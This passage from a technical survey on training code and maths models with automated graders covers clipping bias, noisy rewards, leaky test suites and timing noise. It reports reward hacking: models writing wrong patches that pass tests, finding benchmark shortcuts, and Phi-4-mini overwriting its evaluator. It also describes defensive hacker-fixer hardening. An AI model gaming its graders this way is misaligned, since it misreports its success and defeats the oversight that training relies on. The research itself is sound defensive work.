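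Suppose a token's ratio has drifted to 1.3, and its rollout in the next update has an advantage of +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the advantage is +1, the objective is min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2. A small change in the ratio doesn't alter this value, so the token receives no push. If the advantage is −1, the objective is min(−1.3, −1.2) = −1.3, and lowering the ratio improves it. The upward push has vanished and the downward push remains, so on average the update lowers the token's probability. At a ratio of 0.7 the downward push vanishes instead, and the update raises the probability. Plesner and colleagues prove the general result for their whole-group flips at a rate of one half. The expected objective is then

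$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|A|\,\big(\max(w - 1 - \varepsilon,\, 0) + \max(1 - \varepsilon - w,\, 0)\big),$$

which is zero inside the limits and decreases with distance from them.

Clipping thus pulls the policy back towards the one that produced the batch, but the strength of the pull differs between likely and unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit of 1.2, because its ratio cannot exceed 1.11, whereas a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit when its probability rises to 0.012. As a result, improbable behaviours become relatively less likely, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* in the newsletter Interconnects.

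The bias can be calculated for a choice between a common option with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. If an early update changes the difference between their logits by 0.4, with either direction equally likely, the rare option's probability becomes 0.142 or 0.069. Its ratios to the original probability, 1.42 and 0.69, are both outside the clipping limits. The common option's ratios are 0.95 and 1.03, which are within the limits, so it receives no average push from clipping. In the next update, with fresh random rewards, the average push on the rare option's logit is −0.061 after the rise and +0.032 after the fall, in units of the advantage. The downward push is almost twice as strong because the gradient of a ratio is proportional to the ratio. If the early change is 0.21 instead, only the rise crosses a limit, so the average push is entirely downward.

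Over many batches, this bias makes common behaviours more common, whether or not they are correct. Shao and colleagues propose this mechanism to explain their result, and give the example of reasoning in code, which pretraining had already made likely in Qwen2.5-Math. The same bias would lower accuracy in a model whose common behaviour is poor. It should usually move runs from the same model in the same direction, so the opposite results that Oertell and colleagues obtained with GRPO suggest that chance also affects the outcome.

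The mechanism is compatible with Rad and colleagues' finding that clipping changes the average update only at second order in the learning rate. This correction is small relative to the first-order term when the grader is informative, but when $J$ is zero, the first-order term disappears and the correction can be the only systematic movement left. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, all ratios are 1 and clipping introduces no bias.

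### Other explanations for the gains

Clipping can move a policy, but this doesn't prove that it caused a gain of 21.4 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination, the presence of the benchmark's problems in the model's pretraining data. Gupta and Joshi report its main evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) explains the same idea through the model's internals, identifying layers in which training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

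*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) agrees that clipping under random rewards makes outputs more predictable, but finds that greater predictability alone is not enough to improve accuracy. It also reports gains in settings without contamination. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

The starting score also affects the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in an online critique that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without training. A model that scores badly because of the prompt can improve by learning the expected answer format, which requires little information from the grader.

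### Why the noise experiments differ

The length of training explains much of the difference in tolerance. Plesner and colleagues sampled 48 prompts at each of 260 steps from only 374 problems, so each problem came up about 33 times, with grader errors drawn afresh each time. With that much repetition, a policy that learns at less than half speed can still approach its ceiling. Rad and colleagues made two passes through a much larger set of harder problems, and their clean runs were probably still improving when training stopped, so slower learning would directly lower final accuracy.

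Task difficulty may explain why the studies disagree about which error does more harm. The signal-to-noise calculation implies that false positives do more harm when correct outputs are rare, and false negatives when they are common. In the coding experiment, the policy solved between 13% and 21% of problems, and false positives did more harm. On GSM8K, the formulas give an accuracy after clean training of 40% to 53% for the smaller model and 61% to 68% for the larger one. False positives did more harm to the smaller model, and false negatives did slightly more to the larger one. This pattern agrees with the calculation, but the differences are small and the GSM8K results come from single runs.

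Whether noise appears to harm a policy also depends on the measure. With 40% of groups flipped, Plesner and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4% with or without noise. These are the best scores from only two runs per setting.

Neither measure shows how accurately the trainer estimated the gradient. With 30% of groups flipped, an update based on six whole groups has a 26% chance that at least half of them are inverted. Many updates must therefore have pointed in poor directions, yet the final reward fell by only about 2 points. In *Spurious Rewards*, training on random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, although the grader's expected gradient was zero. Measuring the accuracy of a gradient estimate requires comparing it with a reference gradient from many clean rollouts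 at the same checkpoint, and the reported results include no such comparison.

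## Compilers and test suites as graders

In the experiments above, researchers chose the error rates and usually sampled new errors each time. The errors of an ordinary test suite mostly persist, because a missing test is missing on every run. The effect of these errors on training depends on where in the grading process they arise and on how often the policy writes programs that benefit from them.

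### From a program to a reward

A model's answer usually mixes explanation with code, so the grader first extracts the program. If the answer contains no marked code block, or the length limit cut it off, the program fails however good its logic is. The grader then compiles the program or, in a language such as Python, parses it. This step checks syntax and sometimes types but not behaviour, and an empty file passes it. Next, the grader runs the program on each test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, and compares the result with the expected one. Finally, it combines the verdicts into a reward. If $s_k$ is 1 when the program passes test $k$ of $K$ and 0 when it fails, the two usual rewards are

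$$R_{\text{binary}} = s_1 s_2 \cdots s_K, \qquad R_{\text{pass rate}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k.$$

Tests can pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones. A sorting function that fails only on empty lists will pass a suite that doesn't include one. A correct solution can fail because a test requires error-message wording that the task didn't specify. Running the same tests on the same program again gives the same result, so it reveals neither kind of error.

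Flaky tests are different, because their outcome changes between runs on identical code. The cause may be unseeded random numbers, a network connection, tests that depend on the order in which they run, or a busy machine that pushes a slow but correct program over the time limit. These failures correspond most naturally to random errors, but published rates are scarce. Gupta and Joshi compile measured error rates for answer checkers, test suites and judges, but give none for verdicts that change on identical code. The nearest figures come from audits that first check a known correct solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that one of 50 such solutions failed on SWE-bench Verified and none of 19 on R2E-Gym, two sets of tasks in which a model must repair real open-source Python projects. These figures count broken environments and don't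 show how often a verdict changes between runs.

Even rare flakiness matters when a suite is large and the reward is binary. Suppose each test independently has a 0.1% chance of failing a correct program. A suite of three tests then rejects 0.3% of correct programs, and a suite of 105 rejects 10%. In a group of eight correct programs, the chance of at least one spurious failure is 2.4% with the smaller suite and 57% with the larger. Such a failure adds pure noise to the gradient, because the group would otherwise have equal rewards and contribute nothing. A fault that fails all eight programs together does less harm, because the rewards stay equal.

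### Partial credit

A binary reward gives the same score to a program that crashes immediately and one that fails a single test out of a hundred, so a group containing only failures gives no gradient. Before training, Rad and colleagues' model solved 12.8% of coding problems on the first attempt. If every problem had this pass rate, a third of groups of eight would contain only failures. The actual share is higher because problems differ in difficulty, and very hard ones produce almost nothing but failures.

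The pass rate distinguishes between such programs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether it also leads to better policies. They trained three models on 3,521 problems for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and evaluated them on 403 other problems. They used each batch for a single update and applied no KL penalty, so neither clipping nor regularisation could affect the comparison. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

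| Model and algorithm | 1 attempt, binary | 1 attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit never clearly raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt, and it lowered the share solved within 16 attempts in all four settings. With GRPO, the first model learned faster under partial credit early on, but the lead disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that dividing by the standard deviation magnified small differences in pass rate. If 15 programs each pass 50 of 100 tests and a sixteenth passes 51, the sixteenth gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, the same as a single correct program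 among 15 that fail every test.

Two variants did no better. Giving harder tests more weight gave 40.4% on the first attempt and 55.3% within 16 attempts. Shang and colleagues cite evidence for starting with partial credit and switching to a binary reward later, but switching a third of the way through training gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout.

A lack of intermediate scores doesn't explain these results. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in them scored strictly between 0 and 1.

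### What the gradient probe found

Li and colleagues then examined the gradient itself. They took an early checkpoint from a run with pass-rate rewards and chose tasks for which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test, the situation in which partial credit should help most. They kept the 392 tasks for which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could supply a fully correct reference solution $y^*$. For each task they made one small update with the group's advantages and measured the change in the log-probability of $y^*$. With a small step size $\eta$, this change is approximately

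$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} \hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

so it is positive when the group's update points partly towards the reference solution.

The changes in log-probability clustered near zero. When Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the reference solution to the group and gave it a reward of 1, the log-probability rose noticeably under both binary and pass-rate rewards. Without this addition, a binary reward gives no update, so by this measure partial credit achieved little more than no reward.

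Updates based on one program at a time showed why. In 20 randomly chosen groups, some programs typically raised the probability of the reference solution and others lowered it, so the effects largely cancelled. The pass rate often favoured the ones that lowered it. In one task, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program close to the correct method failed all of them because of a small mistake. If two other programs in a group of four had each passed 40%, the advantages would be 1.45 for the brute-force program, −1.38 for the nearly correct one and −0.03 for each of the other two. More rollouts wouldn't help, because the pass rate ranks the brute-force program higher.

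To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that needed only a small repair and those that took an unproductive approach. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds, and in 116 of these the best unproductive program had a higher pass rate than the best repairable one. In 225 of the 392 groups, at least one unproductive program had a positive advantage while a repairable one had a negative advantage.

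The probe has limits as a measure of progress. The policy might become more likely to write a correct program without becoming more likely to write DeepSeek-R1's version. The comparison with an added solution is also generous, since a rewritten version of the reference raises the probability of the reference. The judge classed any program with a different core algorithm as unproductive, although such programs can also be repaired. The training results don't depend on these choices and are the stronger evidence against partial credit.

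### Random perturbations of discrete rewards

Another response to silent groups is to add noise to the rewards. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds an independent random number with mean zero to each rollout's reward before computing the advantages. In the main experiments, this number was either uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or normal with the same standard deviation, 0.029. Without standardisation, the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because it is unrelated to the output, but increases the variance of the estimate.

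Wei and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and geometry, not on code. Compared with ordinary GRPO, adding normally distributed noise raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 89.1% to 90.8% on GSM8K and from 48.0% to 52.6% on MATH. A related model for images improved from 43.1% to 44.7% on geometry problems. In their plots, 1,000 training steps with noise gave better results than 9,000 without it. Llama and Mistral models also improved, which matters because some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. Adding noise to a reward model's continuous scores had no visible effect.

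Their theoretical explanation is weak. It relies on the result from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance slows training, but that result concerns fixed differences between the scores of different outputs. Noise redrawn for every rollout leaves each output's average reward unchanged, so it adds no such differences and the exact gradient stays as small as before.

When all the programs in a group fail, their rewards are only the random numbers. GRPO divides these by their standard deviation, which scales them up until the mean squared advantage is 1, as in any other group. A perturbation of 0.03 changes almost nothing in a group with both passes and failures, but here it produces a full-sized step in a random direction where the advantages would otherwise all be zero. Such steps might help a policy leave a plateau, and clipping can give them a systematic component,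 but they contain no information about which failed program is closer to being correct.

This account doesn't fit all the results. It implies that the size of the noise should hardly matter as long as it is small, but Wei and colleagues found that a range of 0.01 helped less than 0.05. (A range of 0.5 lowered performance, as expected when the noise is comparable to the reward.) The benefit is also in some tension with the coding experiments of Plesner and colleagues, where errors drawn separately for each rollout did more harm than errors shared by the group. Test-suite rewards are discrete too, so the method may work for them, but the reported gains don't establish this.

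### What audits of test suites measure

Rajan's audit checked whether wrong solutions could pass the tests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote patches meant to pass a task's existing tests while leaving the behaviour wrong, and the project's own test runner graded them. Rajan sampled 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and dropped one because its correct solution failed. A wrong patch passed on 14 of the remaining 49, which the paper gives as 28.5%. Nine of the 14 took one attempt, and the other five took further rounds in which the model could learn from its failures. On R2E-Gym, with one attempt per task, a wrong patch passed on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result (25%).

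Both samples are small, so the standard 95% intervals are wide, running from about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. All 14 weak tasks in the SWE-bench Verified sample came from two of the benchmark's twelve projects. Both percentages are shares of tasks on which a deliberate search found at least one wrong patch that passed. They are not estimates of the false positive rate $\rho_0$, which is the share of a policy's own wrong programs that pass.

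Rajan also compared the scores of 134 models submitted to SWE-bench Verified. The models solved 14.1 percentage points more of the tasks with weak tests than of the others, after adjustment for difficulty as rated by human developers (95% interval 11.8 to 16.5). Rajan attributes this difference to weak tests inflating the scores. But the interval treats the models as independent, although they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the two projects with weak tests are easier for models in some way that the human ratings miss, every model will show the same difference.

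OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, found the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and at least 59.4% of these had such tests. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate among the audited problems is high partly because of how OpenAI selected them, since models will often fail a problem with a faulty test.

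Tasks that give a model control of a computer's command line have similar weaknesses. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models look for shortcuts on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, without access to the graders' source code. The models found at least one shortcut on 323 tasks (16%). A language model classified the successful attempts as shortcuts or legitimate solutions, and a manual check of the first 49 affected tasks found no mistakes.

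These audits show that wrong solutions can pass, but not how often a policy in training would write such solutions or what it would learn from being rewarded for them.

### Training on a leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, addressed this with an experiment whose main analyses and criteria were preregistered. The tasks came from MBPP, the set of short Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and the MBPP+ extension adds about 105 more. Zhang trained one policy with the original tests as the grader (the leaky arm) and another with only the additional tests (the hardened arm). The arms were otherwise identical, each using Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, 250 training problems, groups of eight, 400 GRPO steps, no KL penalty and five random seeds.

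The additional tests also scored both arms on 292 held-out problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a second benchmark, HumanEval+. If anything, scoring with these tests favours the hardened arm, because it trained on the same kind of test. Zhang decided beforehand to call the leaky tests non-inferior if the hardened arm's lead was below 1.5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

The lead in held-out performance was 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74 and a one-sided upper bound of 0.75, although the leaky arm had earned 8.37 points more reward during training. False passes, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, made up about 15% of rewarded programs, rising only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The weak tests inflated the proxy reward without measurably affecting held-out performance.

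The additional tests have faults of their own, so not every false pass was a wrong program. Zhang checked all 2,821 false passes in the main experiment against written rules and classed 47.6% as wrong programs, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest came from causes such as faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions and resource limits. Earlier versions of the rules had classed 68.8% and 59.9% as wrong. This part of the analysis was exploratory, because Zhang did not specify it before seeing the data.

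A check that needs little compute predicted, before training, which problems would produce many false passes. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the additional tests. On problems where this share was above zero, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Results were similar for two other models.

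| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the check and false passes in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false passes on leaky problems, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| False passes that were genuinely wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Hardened arm's lead on leaky held-out problems, in points | 1.6 | −1.4 | positive but imprecise |

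The last row is also exploratory, and its results differ in sign. Even for the first model, five problems account for 60% of the lead. The 62.8% in the row above comes from the least thorough of the three checks, so it isn't evidence that the Llama model was affected more.

### Why random noise did not predict the result

Plesner and colleagues found that random grading errors did little harm, but those errors averaged out over repeated visits to a problem. An incorrect program that passes its MBPP tests is rewarded on every visit. Such persistent errors can ruin training, as with the grader that passed any answer containing the word "python".

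The overall error rates don't determine the effect on training either. If the additional tests are treated as the truth, Zhang's figures imply that the original tests passed about 18% of wrong programs and failed about 1% of correct ones, so $J$ was roughly 0.8. Random errors with this $J$ would slow training slightly, but persistent errors could leave performance intact or destroy it, depending on which programs they reward, since that determines the covariance term.

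Zhang argues that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach new ones. Samples from the untrained models support this. On 9 of the 11 problems with the most persistent false passes, the untrained models' false passes contained the characteristic wrong result at least as often as those from training. False and genuine passes in the same group also receive equal advantages, so the reward does not favour the false ones. Wrong programs receive all of the positive advantage only when every pass in the group is false, which happened in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one pass.

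The kind of error also matters. One word could earn a reward on every arithmetic problem, but a program that exploits a missing test on one MBPP problem is usually useless on the next. Even the most persistent source of false passes gave the policy little to copy, because its 55 genuinely wrong programs were all different.

The small amount of training limits what the experiment can show. The paper's totals imply two groups of eight per step, so each run visited a problem only about three times, compared with about 33 in the coding experiment of Plesner and colleagues. Held-out accuracy on MBPP rose by only 2.3 to 2.9 points in either arm, so a margin of 1.5 points is more than half of the total gain. The observed upper bound of 0.75 points is more informative, but a policy that changed so little had few chances to exploit its grader.

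Zhang also ran 800-step versions with the two smaller replication models, three seeds per arm, and again found no growth in the share of groups whose passes were all false. The test was sensitive for deepseek-coder, but for Llama it would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. The longer runs still covered each of the same 250 problems only about six times. Larger models, longer programs and heavier training remain untested.

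### Errors shared within a group

A missing test affects every rollout that makes the mistake it would have caught, so grading errors can cluster within a group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this clustering for rule-based checkers that compare a final mathematical answer with a reference. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced eight answers to each of 24,998 problems. The correlation between the checker's errors on two answers to the same problem was 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). A partial run with a larger model gave 0.66. The correlation was high for answers such as square roots (0.69) and absent for answers with units.

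Survey statisticians convert such a correlation into an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative about the average. For eight rollouts it is

$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} = 1.7.$$

A correlation of this size can appear even if the errors on each problem are independent. Suppose the checker has an error rate $e_x$ on problem $x$ and errs independently on each answer. Across all problems, the correlation within a group is then

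$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e_x)}{\bar e\,(1 - \bar e)},$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error rate. If the checker errs 60% of the time on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest, this equals 0.57. Xin acknowledges that shared difficulty may explain part of the measured correlation and does not separate it out. The figure is strong evidence that error rates differ between problems, but not that one error on a problem makes another more likely.

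An effective sample size of 1.7 describes how well a group of eight rollouts estimates an average error rate. It doesn't mean that the group gives only as good a gradient estimate as 1.7 rollouts, because the policy gradient depends on differences within the group. If all eight answers are correct and the checker rejects them all, the policy loses a chance to learn but isn't pushed in a wrong direction. In Xin's data, 65% to 67% of groups had equal rewards, compared with the 9% to 10% expected if every problem had the same pass rate. Differences in difficulty between problems would produce much of this gap even with a perfect checker.

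Shared false passes in code do more damage when other rollouts in the group fail, because wrong programs that pass are then scored against programs that don't. This happened in the groups Zhang found in which every pass was false. Any two of four versions of Xin's checker differed on the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups, but agreement between similar checkers does not show that they are right, since they can share the same mistakes.

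### Adding and checking tests

The most direct way to fix a missing test is to write it. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding the tests of HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 19% to 29%. Zhang's experiment suggests focusing on a small number of problems, since 18 of the 250 training problems accounted for about half of the false passes, although some of these reflected faults in the additional tests. Programs written during training can also be used to audit the tests, and they revealed false passes on 74 problems that the check before training had marked as clean. On these models, better tests mainly made the training reward more accurate and did little to improve the policy.

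New tests can be wrong too, especially when a language model writes them. Rajan tried to repair 11 tasks with low scores for grading quality. A language model wrote tests to reject the known wrong patches, and a second step, also using a language model, judged whether each test would work. This step classed 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired. But when Rajan ran the new tests on the correct solutions, 65 of 105 failed. Some called functions wrongly, and others checked for the opposite of the documented behaviour.

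Rajan then required every new test to pass on the correct solution before the judge saw it. Under this rule, the tests already written repaired only 3 of the 11 tasks. Letting the model try again raised the number to 9. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for a different approach, so the gain came from the second attempt. Rajan still relied on the judge's opinion of whether a test blocks the wrong patch, so the 9 repairs are less certain than the 65 failures.

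Judges that read programs without running them could supplement the tests. Zhang asked two strong models to tell genuine passes from false ones among programs written by the small trained models. GPT-5.6 ranked a genuine pass above a false one about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 90%. On its own programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure fell to 62%. The two sets of programs differ, and a strong model's errors may be harder to spot, so the drop doesn't show that the model favours its own work. These comparisons were exploratory and covered only MBPP.

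### Isolating and hardening the grader

Adding tests does not help if the model's program can change the verdict, which it may be able to do when it shares a process or writable files with its grader. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its evaluator. It eventually did so in 99.9% of rollouts, while its true success rate on the first attempt was 1.2%. Its early attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed and became less common before it found a version that worked, so a period of training with few attempts does not rule out later success. In another experiment from the survey, by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to exploit a test harness they could overwrite. When six models were first trained on examples of which 1.2% contained such exploits, two began exploiting the harness within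 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the other four did so little or not at all.

The remedy is to run the tests in a separate process and keep their files and measuring tools where the program cannot alter them. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening a set of graders for tasks that use software tools reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of genuine success.

Zhong and colleagues automated this work with three roles. A "hacker" model looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" model changes the grader to block it, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. If the honest solution fails, the system discards the change. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the system reaches a limit on rounds. The hacker can read the grader's source code, an advantage that later attackers don't have. Tasks that use the same grader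 share the changes made to it.

The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models then attacked the result, either using published descriptions of exploits or without hints. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, and on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers general command-line work.

| Benchmark | Attack | Before | After |
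|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 39% | 17% |

The difference between the benchmarks probably comes from how they grade. All the KernelBench tasks in the study use the same grading code, so a repair found on one task protects the others. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured the results on a single task. Terminal Bench has separate tests for each task, so a shared repair cannot add a test that a particular task lacks.

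The honest solver limits false negatives, but it can reveal only those that affect the solutions it tries. On Terminal Bench, a language model attempted each task from scratch, so the solutions varied. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues instead used one stored reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of compiling code along with the exploits, and the check did not detect this because the reference solution did not compile code that way.

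## Timers as graders

A test suite usually gives the same verdict every time it runs the same program, but a timer gives a slightly different result on each run. Developers still need a timer to train a model to write fast programs, because training for correctness alone does little for speed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the tests of competitive-programming problems. After training, 43.5% of its programs were correct, but only 7.7% were both correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions.

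### Why running times vary

A timer measures everything between its start and its stop. The operating system may pause the program to run another one, and other jobs on the machine compete for the processor, caches and memory. Starting a program also takes time unrelated to its algorithm. Conditions change over hours or weeks too, for example when the machine's load rises or an administrator moves the service to new hardware.

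For a machine in a fixed state, Chambon and colleagues model the measured duration as

$$d_{\text{obs}} = d_{\text{true}}\,(1 + \epsilon_{\text{mult}}) + \epsilon_{\text{add}}.$$

The first error is proportional to the running time. The second is some number of milliseconds regardless of the running time, so it matters most for short programs. Chambon and colleagues cite *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2024), known as PIE, which reported apparent speedups of 1.91 times on identical code.

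Timing errors are jitter if they are independent from run to run. Drift is a change in the machine's state that affects many runs in a row.

### How often a timer ranks two programs wrongly

Suppose that two correct programs take 80 and 88 ms and that each run adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 ms. The difference between two measured times then has a mean of 8 ms and a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{2} = 28.3$ ms. The slower program appears faster with probability

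$$\Phi(-8/28.3) = 0.39,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last column of the table assumes that the machine also ran 15 ms slower throughout the period in which it timed the faster program.

| Measurement | Wrong order, jitter only | Wrong order, jitter and drift |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 88 ms, one run each | 39% | 60% |
| 80 and 88 ms, average of ten runs each | 19% | 78% |
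| 800 and 880 ms, one run each | 0.2% | 1% |

Ten short runs take as long as one run on inputs ten times larger, but the larger inputs are far more effective because they increase the difference between the programs' running times tenfold and leave the fixed error unchanged. They would not help against a proportional error, which grows with the running time.

When there is drift, averaging more runs makes the result worse. The drift makes the faster program appear to take 95 ms, and the extra runs make the timer rank it second more consistently.

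If a trainer gives a reward of 1 to the faster program and 0 to the slower, an error rate of 39% in each direction means a $J$ of 0.22. By the $1/J^2$ rule, the trainer needs about 20 times as many rollouts for the same precision. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 2.5 times, and with the larger inputs the trainer needs almost no extra rollouts.

Jitter can also change the direction of the expected gradient if the reward is not a linear function of the measured time. Suppose the reward is a reference time of 100 ms divided by the measured time. A program that always takes 100 ms earns 1. A program that takes 50 or 150 ms with equal probability has the same average time but earns an average reward of 1.33. Adding rollouts does not remove this bias toward variable programs, but averaging several timings of each program before dividing reduces it.

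### Longer tests on isolated machines

Chambon and colleagues started from DeepMind Code Contests, a collection of competitive-programming problems. Its original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, about as long as the short programs in the example. They used a language model to write generators for larger inputs, and kept the tests on which human solutions agreed. The resulting speed tests averaged 0.334 seconds, and 6.9% took more than a second, compared with 0.4% of the original tests.

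A timer has little to measure if all of a problem's tests take about the same time. Chambon and colleagues therefore kept only problems on which the interquartile range of test durations was at least 30% of the median. This left 1,302 of 2,723 problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation. In shorter runs, they compared a model trained on problems that met this criterion with one trained on problems that didn't, both with a reward based on speed rankings. The share of programs that were correct and among the fastest 30% was 16.1% for the first model and 9.1% for the second.

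The choice of machine mattered as much as the choice of tests. At first the programs ran on the training workers, where they competed with the language model for processor time and memory. Chambon and colleagues repeatedly timed unchanged programs there and ranked them against a fixed set of human solutions. Across 23 problems and 425 reruns, a program's best and worst positions differed by 41.2 percentile points on average, and the standard deviation of its position was 11 points. On a separate service that reserves processor cores for each job, the standard deviation was 2.1 points, although on a different set of problems.

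Chambon and colleagues tried to convert local timings into isolated ones by fitting four kinds of curve to 36,660 pairs of measurements. On problems left out of the fit, each curve predicted worse than a constant would have. Local noise could also be mistaken for useful variation. By local timings, 81% of problems met the criterion for varied durations, compared with 48% by isolated timings.

Jitter remained after isolation. Repeated timings of the same program on the same test had an average standard deviation of 12.4 ms, enough that the 80 and 88 ms programs would still appear in the wrong order 32% of the time. Longer tests reduce this risk, as does averaging a program's position over the roughly 120 speed tests for each problem.

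### Correcting for drift

To rank a new program, the trainer compares its times with those of human solutions to the same problem. Timing all the human solutions again for every rollout would be expensive, so Chambon and colleagues stored their times, but the service later changed. They measured the drift by timing human solutions to 33 problems again, about 20 times each, and fitted the correction

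$$d_{\text{new}} = 0.631\, d_{\text{stored}} + 0.053 \text{ seconds}.$$

A stored time of 0.1 seconds becomes 0.116 seconds, and one of 1 second becomes 0.68 seconds. The newer service was faster on long runs but had more fixed overhead, so no single multiplier could correct both times.

Rankings based on the uncorrected times had a rank correlation of 0.54 with rankings based on fresh times, and the correction raised it to 0.96. But a rank correlation does not detect a shift that affects every program equally. In one check, programs written by a model had an average position of 48% against fresh human times, 68% against the uncorrected times and 39% against the corrected ones. After correction, the programs still looked about 9 points faster than they were.

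Small errors in the correction greatly change strict speed scores. The correction's fixed term fell from 53 to 38 ms between two calibrations. When Chambon and colleagues lowered it by a similar amount when evaluating a 32-billion-parameter model trained only for correctness, the share of its programs that were correct and in the fastest 10% fell from 38.8% to 1.2%. The models trained for speed remained ahead throughout, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute percentages.

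Changing the correction used in the training reward made much less difference. Chambon and colleagues trained 16 models with different corrections, and when they evaluated all of them with the same correction, the strict scores were within about 3 points of each other. A likely reason is that a shift shared by all the rollouts for a prompt partly cancels when the trainer subtracts their mean reward.

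Temporary failures of the timing service can be more disruptive. When the service returned no usable result, the trainer ran the program locally. If the program passed a speed test there, the trainer recorded the maximum time of 10 seconds, because the local timing was unreliable. In one run, the share of rollouts that the service handled without this fallback dropped from 98% to 54% within about 20 training steps. The mean reward was 0.02 during this period and 0.34 over the whole run.

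### From durations to a reward

In the most successful design, a program that fails any correctness test gets a reward of −1. If it passes them all, the trainer finds its percentile among the human solutions on each speed test and averages these percentiles. The reward is 1 if the average is within the fastest 30%, and −1 otherwise.

A threshold turns timing noise into false passes and false failures. Suppose one program's true position is 25%, another's is 35%, and the errors are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 2.1 points, as on the isolated service, the first program passes 99% of the time and the second 1%, so $J$ is 0.98. If the standard deviation is 11 points, as measured on the training workers, they pass 68% and 32% of the time, and $J$ is 0.35.

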